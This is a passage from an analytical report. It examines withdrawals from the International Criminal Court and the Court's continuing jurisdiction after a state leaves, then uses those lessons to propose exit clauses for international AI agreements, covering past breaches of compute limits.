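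The revocation took effect on 29 May, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2026). Hungary had already given formal notice of withdrawal, and only a letter to the UN could revoke it. If the government had stopped after the vote in parliament, Hungary would have left on 2 June. Some accounts are unclear about this, such as Ochoa's, which says that parliament formally cancelled Hungary's "threats of withdrawal".

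The campaign group No Peace Without Justice had welcomed Hungary's decision to leave (NPWJ, 2026), arguing that a state that would not carry out basic duties, such as arresting fugitives, should not enjoy the privileges of membership. This is partly right, because a member that openly ignores warrants makes the Court look weak. But leaving would also have ended the Court's jurisdiction over most future crimes on Hungarian territory, which would have hurt the victims of those crimes. Hungary also reversed its decision within a year, which suggests that a government's defiance can be a poor guide to what the country will do next.

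### Why the Philippine notice ran its course

The Philippine withdrawal took effect at the end of the one-year notice period. Duterte's term lasted until 2022, so no presidential election fell within that period, and the Supreme Court ruled on his opponents' challenge too late to cancel the notice.

South Africa's High Court, by contrast, ruled 126 days after the government gave notice, early enough for the government to revoke the notice. A country that wants its courts to stop an unlawful exit therefore needs either a quick procedure or a rule that the government must get approval before it gives notice.

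Whether an election comes in time to reverse a withdrawal depends more on luck. If a country votes every four years and its government gives notice at a random time, a regular election has about a one in four chance of falling within the following year. The chance of a reversal is smaller, because the opposition must also win and take office before the exit date. Governments also choose when to give notice, and one that is worried about a reversal can do so soon after winning an election. Jammeh gave notice three weeks before a vote, perhaps because he did not expect to lose.

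Hungary came close to leaving before its new government could act. If Orbán's government had given notice on 3 April 2025, the day he announced the bill, Hungary would have left on 3 April 2026, before Magyar took office. Passing the bill first delayed the notice by two months, which made the reversal possible.

### Parliamentary approval as a check

A parliament rarely stops an exit that the government wants, because the government usually controls a majority. In Burundi and Hungary, lawmakers easily approved the exit before the government gave notice, so the South African High Court's requirement of prior parliamentary approval would not have stopped either exit.

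Requiring parliamentary approval still has some value because it gives opponents time to organise and makes the government defend its reasons in public. It can also move the exit date past an election, as it did by accident in Hungary. Requiring more than a simple majority would be a stronger check, but it could make governments less willing to join a treaty.

The same check can slow down a reversal. Barrow's government revoked Gambia's notice within about three weeks of taking office, while Hungary's new government went through parliament and finished four days before the withdrawal would have taken effect. A country that requires approval to leave could let its government revoke a notice without approval, since revocation only keeps in force a treaty the country has already accepted.

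### What the notice year gives and what it costs

The notice period also gives the Prosecutor time to act, as Bensouda did in Burundi's case. For victims, that time can matter more than the chance of a reversal, which depends on a court or an election.

The main drawback is that the government also knows the exit date, so officials who fear prosecution have at least a year to destroy files, move money or frighten witnesses. This danger is hard to measure because a government that destroys records successfully leaves little trace. Bensouda's fears for witnesses in Burundi show that prosecutors take it seriously.

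The Statute gives evidence some protection. Destroying evidence or interfering with a witness can be an offence that the Court may try (Article 70), and the Court can ask a State Party to help preserve evidence (Article 93). But a government that faces only a preliminary examination may have no duty to comply with such a request, so the evidence is most at risk before the Prosecutor gets permission to investigate.

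A shorter notice period would leave less time to destroy evidence, but with six months' notice, Hungary would have left in December 2025, four months before the election. South Africa and Gambia would still have revoked their withdrawals in time. In an AI agreement, the length of the notice period would also affect how far a departing state could build up its models and chips before leaving.

Governments can also bargain by giving notice, seeking concessions and then staying. Article 68 does not limit how often a state may give notice and revoke it. Ochoa argues that the 2026 judgment makes this threat less useful for influencing the Prosecutor, because leaving no longer ends an examination that is already open. That is right about jurisdiction, but a government can still threaten to stop paying or to stop cooperating with future investigations, and it risks little by giving notice if it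 can revoke it on the last day.

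## A worked example: what the states now leaving will still owe

Seven members of the Court gave notice of withdrawal between June and November 2026. Any of them can still revoke its notice, as Hungary did four days before its withdrawal was due to take effect. If none does, membership will fall from 125 to 118 during 2027. The Court already has investigations open in Mali and Venezuela and can continue them after those two states leave. For the other five, the Court will probably lose its power over past crimes unless the Prosecutor or another state acts before the exit date.

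### Dates and open proceedings

The United Nations published the dates for four of the states, in *Niger : Retrait* (2026), *Mali* (2026), *Burkina Faso* (2026) and *Chad* (2026). Venezuela deposited its notice on 24 July, according to Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2026). Naoero, the Pacific island state formerly called Nauru, announced its exit in September, and Tajikistan followed in November. The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) counts both among the seven states that had formally begun to leave by 23 November, but does not say when the UN received either state's notice.

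| State | Statute in force for the state | Notice received | Exit date | Open at the Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 1 July 2002 | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 | Nothing public |
| Mali | 1 July 2002 | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 | Investigation |
| Burkina Faso | 1 July 2004 | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 | Nothing public |
| Venezuela | 1 July 2002 | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 | Investigation |
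| Chad | 1 January 2007 | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 | Nothing public |
| Naoero | 1 July 2002 | By 23 November 2026 | By 23 November 2027 | Nothing public |
| Tajikistan | 1 July 2002 | By 23 November 2026 | By 23 November 2027 | Nothing public |

News reports are a poor source for these dates. Niger remains a member until June 2027, but WTOP's *Niger becomes the third country to leave the International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that it had "formally left". The article also said Niger had submitted its letter on a Monday, but the UN received the letter on Thursday 18 June and told the other states about it on Monday 22 June.

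### What survives for each state

The appeals judges ruled in 2026 that, after a state leaves, the Court can act only on matters already under consideration. The next table applies that test to past crimes whose only link to the Court is the departing state's membership.

| State | Past crimes the Court can still try | Past crimes it would lose if nobody opens anything more | Cooperation that continues (examples) |
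|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | Those within the investigation, which covers events since January 2012 | Those from July 2002 to the end of 2011 | With the investigation in Mali |
| Venezuela | Those within the investigation, which covers events since 2014 | Those from July 2002 to the end of 2013 | With the investigation in Venezuela |
| Niger | None | All from 1 July 2002 to 17 June 2027 | With the investigation in Mali |
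| Burkina Faso | None | All from 1 July 2004 to 23 June 2027 | With the investigation in Mali |
| Chad | None | All from 1 January 2007 to 26 July 2027 | With the investigation in Darfur |
| Naoero and Tajikistan | None | All from 1 July 2002 to the day before the exit | With the investigation in Ukraine |

The last column may surprise governments that expect leaving to end their duties. Article 127(2) preserves cooperation with any investigation that began before the exit and with which the state "had a duty to cooperate". It does not require the investigation to concern the departing state, and members have to cooperate with all of the Court's investigations. On this reading, Niger and Burkina Faso must still surrender a suspect from the Mali investigation who enters their territory.

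Tajikistan's case is similar. In March 2026 the Court criticised it for failing to arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2025. His warrant comes from the Ukraine investigation, so Tajikistan would still have to arrest him if he returned in 2028. No judge has yet applied the clause to a former member in this way.

All seven must also pay any contributions they owe up to the exit date.

### Venezuela, with an investigation already open

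Fatou Bensouda opened a preliminary examination of Venezuela on 8 February 2018, the same day she announced the one on the Philippines. Later that year several Latin American states referred Venezuela to the Court (Sifontes Torres, 2026, *Venezuela's "Firm and Unwavering" Decision to Leave the International Criminal Court*). Because of the referral, Karim Khan could open an investigation in 2021 without asking the judges for permission.

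The referral puts the Court in a stronger position with Venezuela than it had with the Philippines. The Prosecutor received it more than eight years before Venezuela's exit date, so the Court doesn't need to rely on the disputed ruling on preliminary examinations. The investigation also began well before the exit, so Venezuela's duty to cooperate is as clear as Burundi's.

The investigation has gone slowly. It concerns alleged crimes against humanity in crackdowns on protesters since 2014, according to *Venezuela to withdraw from International Criminal Court*, an AFP report. The government tried to stop it and lost on appeal in 2024. In August 2025 the appeals judges removed Khan from the case because he had a close family tie to one of the government's lawyers. The Court closed its Caracas office later that year after talks with the government failed. It has made no arrest warrants public.

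Nicolás Maduro, the former president, is out of the Court's reach for a different reason. US forces seized him on 3 January 2026 and took him to the United States, where he faces drug and terrorism charges. The United States is not a member of the Court, so the Statute does not require it to hand him over. The rest of his government largely stayed in place under an interim president, Delcy Rodríguez.

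The scope of the investigation is uncertain. Human Rights Foundation's *Venezuela quits ICC* predicts that it will cover all acts up to the exit date. That is probably right for further repression of the government's opponents, which would continue the events that the states referred. It is less clear for other kinds of crime. For example, if someone alleged that US soldiers committed a war crime during the January operation, the Court would have jurisdiction because the events took place on Venezuelan territory. But the appeals judges have not said how widely a Prosecutor may extend a matter after a state leaves. It would be safer for the Prosecutor to announce an examination of such an allegation before 24 July 2027.

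Sifontes Torres also questions whether the notice is valid. Venezuela's constitution requires elections within 30 days of a permanent vacancy in the presidency. It allows a vice-president to fill a temporary vacancy for 90 days, which the National Assembly may extend once. Sifontes Torres argues that the interim government followed neither rule, and that the Court should not let an unlawful government deprive people of the Court's protection. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state's exit from a human rights treaty should be checked against that state's constitutional procedures.

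The usual view in international law is that whoever effectively controls a state speaks for it, and Sifontes Torres accepts that on this view the notice is valid. The Court would need a good reason to depart from that view, especially as South Africa's unconstitutional notice stood until the government revoked it. The notice's validity matters mainly for crimes committed after July 2027, because the Court can continue its existing investigation either way.

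### Chad, with nothing open

Chad's withdrawal notice is evidence that the Court is not examining Chad. In it, Chad complains that the Prosecutor has only one preliminary examination under way, concerning Nigeria. The Court could be examining Chad confidentially, but the appeals judges relied partly on the fact that the Philippine examination had been publicly announced.

If the Court has nothing open on Chad by the end of 26 July 2027, it will probably be unable to act on crimes committed during Chad's 20 years of membership, unless the Security Council or a later Chadian government gives it a new basis. Some commentators have assumed otherwise. Mark Kersten, in Justice in Conflict's *Under pressure from Washington, states are withdrawing from the ICC* (2026), writes that the Court will retain jurisdiction over both Venezuela and Chad for their time as members. This is right for crimes within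 the Venezuelan investigation, but for Chad it overlooks the difference between having jurisdiction and being able to exercise it.

The Prosecutor could prevent this by announcing a preliminary examination before Chad leaves, but Chad would probably have no duty to help unless an investigation had also been opened before then. The quickest way to get one would be for another member to refer Chad, as happened with Venezuela.

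The same steps are available for Niger and Burkina Faso, where the loss could be greater. Human Rights Watch's *Sahel countries withdrawal from ICC betrays victims* (2026) describes growing international condemnation of atrocities by the security forces of Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali. The Court has an investigation that could cover these atrocities only in Mali. If soldiers had massacred villagers on both sides of the Mali-Burkina Faso border in 2025, the Court could still try the killings in Mali after June 2027, but it could try those in Burkina Faso only if an examination there had begun in time.

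Chad also matters to the Court's investigation in neighbouring Darfur. Since 2023, almost 900,000 people have fled from Darfur to Chad, where the Court's investigators have done most of their work on the conflict. Kersten fears that Chad's exit could cut off the Court's access to witnesses among these refugees. Chad should still have to cooperate, because the Darfur investigation was open before Chad joined the Court. But investigators also need visas, travel permits and protection, and a reluctant government can delay all of these without openly refusing a request.

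### The charge of selective justice

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, belong to the Alliance of Sahel States. When they announced their exits in September 2025, they accused the Court of serving "imperial" interests, according to JURIST's *Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announce withdrawal from International Criminal Court*. Burkina Faso wrote in its notice that it had joined hoping for an impartial court but found a "selective and politicized tool". Mali and Niger also wrote that others had exploited the Court for political purposes.

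Chad makes the same complaint with figures. By its count, nine of the Court's 13 investigations and the cases against six of the seven people in detention concerned African countries. It adds that African courts can now do this work themselves, citing the special court in Senegal that tried Chad's former president, Hissène Habré.

The departing states could make this argument more strongly than they do in their notices. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Court, but as permanent members of the Security Council they can help refer Sudan or Libya to it and veto any referral of themselves. The Court's investigation in Afghanistan originally included possible crimes by US forces, but since 2021 prosecutors have given that part low priority and concentrated on the Taliban and the former Afghan government, according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal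 Court, Rubio announces* (2026). A West African government could reasonably conclude that the Court pursues people from weak states but not from powerful ones.

Chad's count of investigations is out of date, however. The Court's web page for the *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) lists 18 investigations, ten in Africa and eight elsewhere. African governments asked for many of the investigations. Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali all referred events on their own territory. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims' Access to Justice* adds that prosecutors have since sought warrants against Russian and Israeli leaders.

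The complaint is stronger when it is about who stands trial than when it is about where the Court investigates. Despite those warrants, Putin and Netanyahu are free, while nearly everyone the Court is holding comes from an African case. States more readily hand over militia leaders and politicians who have lost power than the leaders of strong countries.

It explains less well why the three Sahel governments are leaving. Human Rights Watch notes that their letters leave out the allegations against their own forces. The Court's first two convictions from Mali were for members of an Islamist armed group that had fought the state, so the investigation has so far helped the government more than hurt it, though it could still turn to Mali's soldiers. A regional court might be fairer, but Habré was convicted more than 25 years after he fell from power, and most of the Sahel's victims have no such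 court.

### The US campaign

On 13 July 2026, three weeks after the Sahel notices, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to "dismantle the threat" the Court posed to US sovereignty. Senior officials and ambassadors were to lobby other governments, according to LatinNews' *US welcomes Venezuela's withdrawal from ICC* (2026). An official said in The Irish Times' *Marco Rubio starts campaign to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026) that states that relied on US assistance and stayed in the Court could face sanctions, travel bans and visa revocations.

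Rubio argues that the Court claims power over Americans even though their country never accepted it. He cited the Afghanistan investigation and activists' calls to treat US deportations and military strikes as international crimes. The objection that a treaty should not bind a country that has not joined it has some force, but the Court's claim depends on where a crime takes place, and a US soldier abroad is also subject to local criminal law. Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, told the newspaper that the Court claims no jurisdiction over conduct in the United States. Just Security's *Rubio wants help dismantling ICC* argues that the only current Court work Washington objects to concerns Israel, which Rubio left out.

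The pressure is clearest in Chad's case. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reports Chad's foreign minister as saying that, in a phone call on 23 July, a US official expressed concerns about the Court and asked Chad to reconsider its membership. Chad gave notice of withdrawal four days later. The reasons the UN published from Chad's letter do not mention the call. Chad may well have believed what it wrote about selective justice, but it had been a member for 19 years without acting on that belief.

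Venezuela's reasons are more mixed. Kersten sees its exit as both doing Washington's bidding and preparing for possible warrants against its leaders. The timing fits the first reason, since Venezuela gave notice 11 days after Rubio's announcement, and the State Department welcomed its "partnership". But the National Assembly had voted unanimously to repeal the law ratifying the Statute on 11 December 2025, when Maduro, an opponent of the United States, was still president, as The Star's *Venezuelan lawmakers pave way for withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2025) reported. US pressure probably explains why Venezuela left in July better than why it wanted to leave.

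The Sahel states announced their decision to withdraw ten months before the US campaign began. Pohl (2026), in *Kindred Spirits?*, warns against treating the two as a single backlash. The Sahel governments complain that the Court spares powerful countries, whereas the US government wants it to leave Americans and their allies alone. Meeting the US demand would give the Sahel governments more to complain about.

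The US campaign against the Court has had limited success. At a UN meeting on 22 September, Donald Trump called on all members to leave (Anderson, 2026, *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*). Only Naoero heeded the call at that meeting (Arab News, 2026, *Only Naoero heeds Trump's call to abandon ICC*). Four states, including Tajikistan, have begun to leave since July. Sanctions may do more damage than withdrawals. In October the United States extended them from individual officials to the Court itself, effective 7 April 2027. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that they could cripple the Court's work.

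### Whether the rule affects decisions to leave

Before April 2026, a government could hope that leaving would end a preliminary examination. The appeals judgment has largely removed that hope, which might persuade some governments to stay. But it also gives governments a reason to leave before anyone at the Court has begun to examine them, and it gives the Prosecutor a reason to begin examining a member early if it seems likely to leave.

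How strongly the rule deters a government from leaving depends on what the government hopes to gain. Mali's leaders cannot escape the existing investigation by leaving, but they can protect their soldiers from prosecution for most crimes committed in Mali after June 2027. Chad seems to have wanted good relations with Washington, and no survival clause could take that benefit away.

Twelve states have given notice of withdrawal since 2016, including three that changed their minds. Burundi, the Philippines, Mali and Venezuela gave notice while an examination or investigation of their own territory was open. South Africa, Hungary and Tajikistan gave notice after failing to arrest a visiting leader. The other five were Gambia, Niger, Burkina Faso, Chad and Naoero.

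The four states that gave notice despite open files are only weak evidence against deterrence. The law was unsettled when Burundi and the Philippines gave notice, and both governments may have expected an exit to work. Mali and Venezuela gave notice after the judgment, but Mali's announcement of its decision and the vote in Venezuela's parliament came months before it.

That leaves Chad, Naoero and Tajikistan as the only states whose moves to leave became public after the judgment. None of them was publicly under examination, which could be because the rule deterred governments under examination from leaving, or could be chance. Only 14 of the 125 members appear on the Court's lists of investigations and preliminary examinations, so three members picked at random would all be missing from them about 70% of the time.

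Governments that stayed because of the rule are also hard to find, because they rarely give that as their reason. Kenya is a possible example from before the judgment. Its parliament voted to leave in 2013, when the president and his deputy faced charges, but the government never gave notice. It may have seen that leaving would not stop the cases, or it may have found them easier to obstruct as a member.

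There is no clear example of a government leaving early to avoid an examination. In Burundi and the Philippines, the examination began before the government moved to leave. Leaving early would also work only if the Prosecutor did nothing during the notice period.

The member states removed Khan as Prosecutor in July 2026, and the US sanctions are due to take effect ten weeks before Niger's exit date. Announcing an examination costs little, but opening an investigation in time to secure a state's cooperation takes staff and money. In 2027, a Prosecutor might therefore announce examinations of Niger, Burkina Faso and Chad simply to keep the Court's options open. Suspects could challenge those examinations if the Prosecutor then neglected them.

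## Writing an AI agreement's exit clause for past conduct

The Rome Statute's survival clause lets the Court finish what it started before a state left. The AI agreements and drafts whose exit terms are known contain no such clause. If a state broke one of them and left before anyone found out, the remaining members would have no procedure for dealing with the breach. Drafters could copy the Court's rule, which protects matters already open on the exit date, or Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state stays answerable for what it did before it left, even if the complaint comes later.

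### What AI agreements provide on leaving

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later.

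Any party may leave the Framework Convention at any time, without giving reasons (Article 35). The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so leaving takes three to four months from notice. The final clauses do not mention earlier breaches. Under the default rule in the law of treaties, a state probably remains responsible for a breach it committed as a member, but the other members would have nowhere to take the complaint. Article 29 covers only disputes "between Parties" and leaves them to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose.

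Each party owes its first report within two years of joining, so a state that left after 20 months might never file one. Even for states that stay, the Framework Convention does not apply to national defence or to most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and it lets states exempt activities that protect national security. Much of the conduct that worries people about advanced AI would fall outside it.

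In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose far stricter rules. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, and want to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations developers count to measure the compute that goes into a model.

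Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a state could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. During those 12 months it would have to give up its large chip clusters, which would limit what it could do afterwards. The article has no rule on the state's earlier conduct.

The draft's other enforcement articles do not reliably cover a former member's past conduct. Article XI lets a member raise a concern about possible non-compliance "by another Party", which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A former member is no longer a party, so these duties would not apply to it. Article XII applies to former members and allows measures as severe as sabotage and military strikes, but it requires evidence that a state "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at superintelligence.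 A training run that ended two years ago would not qualify unless it was part of ongoing work.

Later proposals have not added a rule for past conduct. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes Article XV as a process for "orderly withdrawal". Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a five-year agreement that a state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, but suggests no procedure for breaches discovered afterwards.

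In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Brunei, Togo, Vietnam and others signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The ministry's account describes an organisation for cooperation and doesn't mention limits on AI or terms for leaving.

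### The European Convention's rule and Russia

The Council of Europe's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has a survival clause that could have served as a model for its Framework Convention on AI. Under Article 58, a state may leave the human rights convention only after five years as a party and on six months' notice, and it keeps its obligations for any act before the exit date that may have violated the convention. The same terms apply to a state that leaves the convention because it is no longer a member of the Council of Europe. The Framework Convention on AI has no such clause, perhaps because it created no court that could hear a late complaint.

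Russia's exit has been the main test of Article 58. The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be bound by the Convention on 16 September. More than 17,000 complaints against it were then pending at the European Court of Human Rights. In January 2023 the court confirmed, in *Fedotova and Others v. Russia*, that it could still decide cases about events up to 16 September 2022. It has also ruled on complaints filed after that date about earlier events. The ICC's rule would allow this only if the matter had been opened before the exit took effect.

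Under Article 58, a state can still face claims over acts from before its exit date, but people must bring those claims by a separate deadline. They must normally complain to the Strasbourg court within four months of the final decision in their own country's courts. If no effective remedy exists there, the four months run from the act itself or from when the victim learned of it.

Russia has largely ignored the court's rulings. In June 2022 it passed laws under which it would not carry out Strasbourg judgments that took effect after 15 March that year. It also stopped taking part in the proceedings, and the judges continued without it. In April 2023 the court ordered Russia to pay Georgia about €130 million over the 2008 war, but Russia did not pay. In July 2025 the court held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014,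 and Russia again showed no sign of complying.

This is poor evidence against Article 58 itself, because Russia had often failed to comply as a member too. When it left, more than 2,000 earlier judgments and settlements still awaited full implementation. The later judgments established in detail what Russia had done, and they would give its victims a basis for claims if a future Russian government decided to settle them. But they have not changed the present government's conduct, and if an AI agreement copied Article 58, its members should expect the same from a powerful state that has left in anger.

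### A secret training run under both rules

An invented case shows how the two rules differ. An agreement with MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP and a 12-month notice period for withdrawal enters into force on 1 January 2028. In March 2029 a laboratory in one member state secretly trains a model using 3 × 10^24 FLOP on 1,600 undeclared chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. The state gives notice on 1 June 2029 and leaves on 1 June 2030. In June 2031 an engineer who has moved abroad hands over the training logs.

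The numbers are realistic. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, 1,600 H100s would pass the limit in about a week and finish this run in 22 days. They think data centres with 10,000 such chips are probably fairly easy to find but are unsure about those with 1,000, so this cluster might well go undetected.

| Situation | Court's rule: a matter must be open by the exit date | European rule: the conduct must predate the exit date |
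|---|---|---|
| Nobody suspected anything before June 2031 | Too late | A claim is possible if it meets the deadline for complaints |
| An inquiry into missing chips was open when the state left | The inquiry continues, but may not extend to the training run | The inquiry continues, and members can also bring a claim about the run |
| The state uses the model in 2031 | Not covered | Not covered |

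The ICC Appeals Chamber did not say how far the Prosecutor may widen an open matter after a state leaves. The same uncertainty applies to the inquiry into missing chips, where a state accused of hiding them would argue that the training run was a different matter.

Under the Court's rule, the notice period also limits how long investigators have to spot a possible violation. In the example, they have 14 months between the end of the run and the state's exit. With the four-month notice period that Finke recommends, the state would have left on 1 October 2029, and investigators would have had about six months.

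Finke has a good reason for choosing such a short notice period. The proposal assumes that a country outside the agreement might start catching up, and that members would need to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. But a drafter who accepts this reasoning should be wary of the Court's rule, because short notice would also let a dishonest state escape liability for past conduct. Under the European rule, the length of the notice period does not affect that liability.

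The Court's rule also works badly for secret breaches. Mass killings leave bodies, witnesses and refugees, and people at the ICC usually know about alleged crimes long before they act on them. If the Court fails to act before a state's exit date, the likely cause is delay. A training run may leave no trace outside the building, so even a quick and well-funded inspectorate could miss it. This argues for the European rule, with limits to make up for the departing state's loss of a date after which nobody can bring up its past.

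### Which breaches should survive

The terms suggested below are inferences from the two courts' experience and from the duties in MIRI's draft. No existing draft contains them.

The exit clause need only keep a former member liable for breaches that could have let it obtain or hide a dangerous model: training above the limit, keeping undeclared chip clusters, and making false declarations about either. It should also cover destroying records to conceal any of these. If it covered every breach, the remaining members could pursue a former member for filing a form late.

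The clause should apply the limit that was in force when a training run took place. MIRI's draft lets a technical body change the thresholds as AI develops and redefine which research the treaty prohibits. If a state legally trained a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 2029 and the body lowered the limit to 5 × 10^23 in 2030, the earlier run should not become a breach.

Runs that continue past the exit date need their own rule. If the laboratory in the example had started its run five days before the exit, it would have used only about 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP before the state left, which is under the limit, and the state would have been free to do the rest of the training afterward. Drafters can prevent this by making it a breach to start a run designed to exceed the limit. The ICC judges dealt with a similar problem in the Burundi case by including continuing crimes that began before the exit.

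### Who may open a claim, and for how long

The ICC's experience shows the danger of letting one official with no deadline decide whether a case starts. The European Court of Human Rights accepts complaints from individuals and from other states, so no single office can block a case by failing to act.

The simplest change for an AI agreement would be to extend MIRI's Article XI so that any member could raise a concern about what a former member did while it still belonged. The technical body should be able to do the same, since members may keep quiet to protect an ally or a source. An independent panel could then decide, within a few months, whether the evidence justified a full inquiry. This review would protect a former member from a rival that used weak allegations to demand access to its military data centres.

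A drafter who still prefers the Court's rule could make every notice of withdrawal open a file automatically. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would already spend the notice year checking that the departing state could not build dangerous AI after it left. They could use the same visits to check its past declarations, so a matter would always be open on the exit date. But if the file covered everything the state had done as a member, the result would be close to the European rule, and adopting that rule openly would be more honest.

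The time limit for claims is harder to set. The ICC's crimes have no limitation period, but that rule would be excessive for a breach of a technical limit. A deadline of four months from discovery, modelled on the Strasbourg court's, might leave too little time to check whether leaked logs were genuine. Physical evidence is also short-lived, because AI chips typically last only a few years, as Scher and colleagues note. Old models also matter less as newer methods reach the same abilities with less compute.

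A reasonable compromise would require members to bring a claim within a year of discovering the breach and within five years of the exit. The five-year limit is a judgment, since no evidence points to exactly that number. In the example, the engineer came forward one year after the exit, so members would have until June 2032 to bring the claim. The clause could extend the five years to ten if the state had destroyed records, because otherwise a state could gain by hiding its breach until the deadline passed.

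The panel should also have a deadline for its ruling, perhaps two years, to avoid the problem the ICC's appeals judges left open. Any remedy it orders should remain in force indefinitely. Duterte was arrested six years after the Philippines left the ICC, and enforcement of an AI agreement might also have to wait for a government willing to comply.

### Records that must exist outside the state

Burundi still had a duty to cooperate after leaving the Court, but it refused. Evidence that only the departing state holds may become unavailable in the same way, so an AI agreement should provide for collecting as much of it as possible while the state is still a member.

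MIRI's draft already requires much of this. Members must send the technical body a register of their chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require states to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance. Under the text's *Article IV*, these reports must include all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The site's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers the text as an illustration and says its writers are not experts in international law.

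These records describe declared activity, but the laboratory in the example used undeclared chips, so the most useful evidence against it might come from another country. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory until its installation. If a foreign manufacturer had shipped 10,000 chips to the state and the state's registers listed only 8,400, the missing 1,600 would support the engineer's story. This comparison works only for chips made after tracking began, which is a reason to start tracking early.

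An exit clause should require a final register shortly before the exit date and require the technical body to keep all the state's records until the period for claims has ended. MIRI's article on chip registers sets no such retention period. The clause should also cover electricity records and the logs of declared data centres, which can show, for example, whether a site drew more power than its registered chips would need.

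A departing state will object to leaving commercial and military secrets with countries that may now be its rivals, especially because MIRI's draft gives the United States and China everything the technical body receives. The state could instead deposit its most sensitive files under seal in a neutral country, where only the panel could open them. Or it could deposit only a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. The state would keep the file itself and could later use the hash to prove the file was genuine. If it refused to produce the file, the panel could treat the refusal as evidence against it.

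People are the other source of evidence. MIRI's draft obliges members to offer asylum to whistleblowers who report an actual violation in good faith, and to their families. That duty falls on the remaining members, so it should still protect an engineer who flees after her state has left. The exit clause should state this expressly, since her report may be the only way anyone learns of a training run.

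### Who decides, and what they can do about it

Under MIRI's draft, an Executive Council decides whether a state has broken the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. The Council must also agree by consensus before a suspected site is inspected, so as worded, either country could block an inspection of its own laboratories during the year after it gives notice of withdrawal. If one of them left, the other would be deciding whether its competitor had broken the agreement.

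A decision like that would persuade few other governments. Finke assumes that great powers would face few material penalties for breaking an AI agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, most of the punishment for a past breach would come from other governments believing the finding. An independent panel, with members appointed before any dispute arose, would be more credible than the Council. It should be able to rule when the former member refuses to take part, as the Strasbourg judges do with Russia, but it should still test the evidence carefully. Someone could forge training logs, so a finding should not rest on one engineer's files alone.

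The remedies in Article XI of MIRI's draft agreement include extra monitoring, giving up hardware and sanctions. A state that has left can refuse inspectors and keep its hardware, so only sanctions clearly remain. Sanctions may add little, because the draft would already deny AI chips to almost every state outside the agreement, so a former member would lose its supply whether or not it had cheated.

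Money would be easier to collect if each state had to pay a deposit, held abroad, when it joined. The state could get the deposit back once the period for claims had passed. The sum would have to matter to a rich country and be affordable for a poor one, so it could vary with national income or the number of chips a state holds.

Companies may also have more to lose abroad than governments do. If a private firm ran the laboratory in the example, the remaining members could fine its foreign subsidiaries or exclude it from their markets, provided their own laws allowed this before the breach. These penalties would not affect a government laboratory with no business abroad, which might encourage a state to use one for a secret run.

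The clause could also reward confession by letting a state that disclosed a past breach during its notice period lose only part of its deposit. The remaining members would then learn that a dangerous model existed, which is worth more to them than the rest of the deposit.

Put together, a short version might read:

> 1. Withdrawal does not release a State from responsibility for having, before its exit date, exceeded the training limit, kept undeclared chips, made a false declaration about either, or destroyed records to conceal such conduct.
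> 2. Any Party or the technical body may bring a claim within one year of discovering the breach and no later than five years after the exit date, or ten years if the State destroyed relevant records.
> 3. Before its exit date, the State shall give the depositary the records listed in the Annex. The depositary shall keep them until the period for claims has ended and the panel has decided all pending claims.
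> 4. The panel shall rule within two years of a claim. It may rule in the State's absence and may draw conclusions from a failure to produce records.
> 5. The depositary shall return the State's deposit when the period in paragraph 3 ends, less any sum the panel has awarded.
> 6. This Article continues to apply if the Agreement expires.

Paragraph 6 matters because the agreement may end. Finke's agreement would last five years, with a possible two-year extension. Without paragraph 6, every state would be free of its obligations at once if the agreement then lapsed, including a state that had cheated in the fourth year. The members would also have to fund the panel and the depositary after the agreement ended, perhaps from the deposits.

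### Where the comparison with the Court fails

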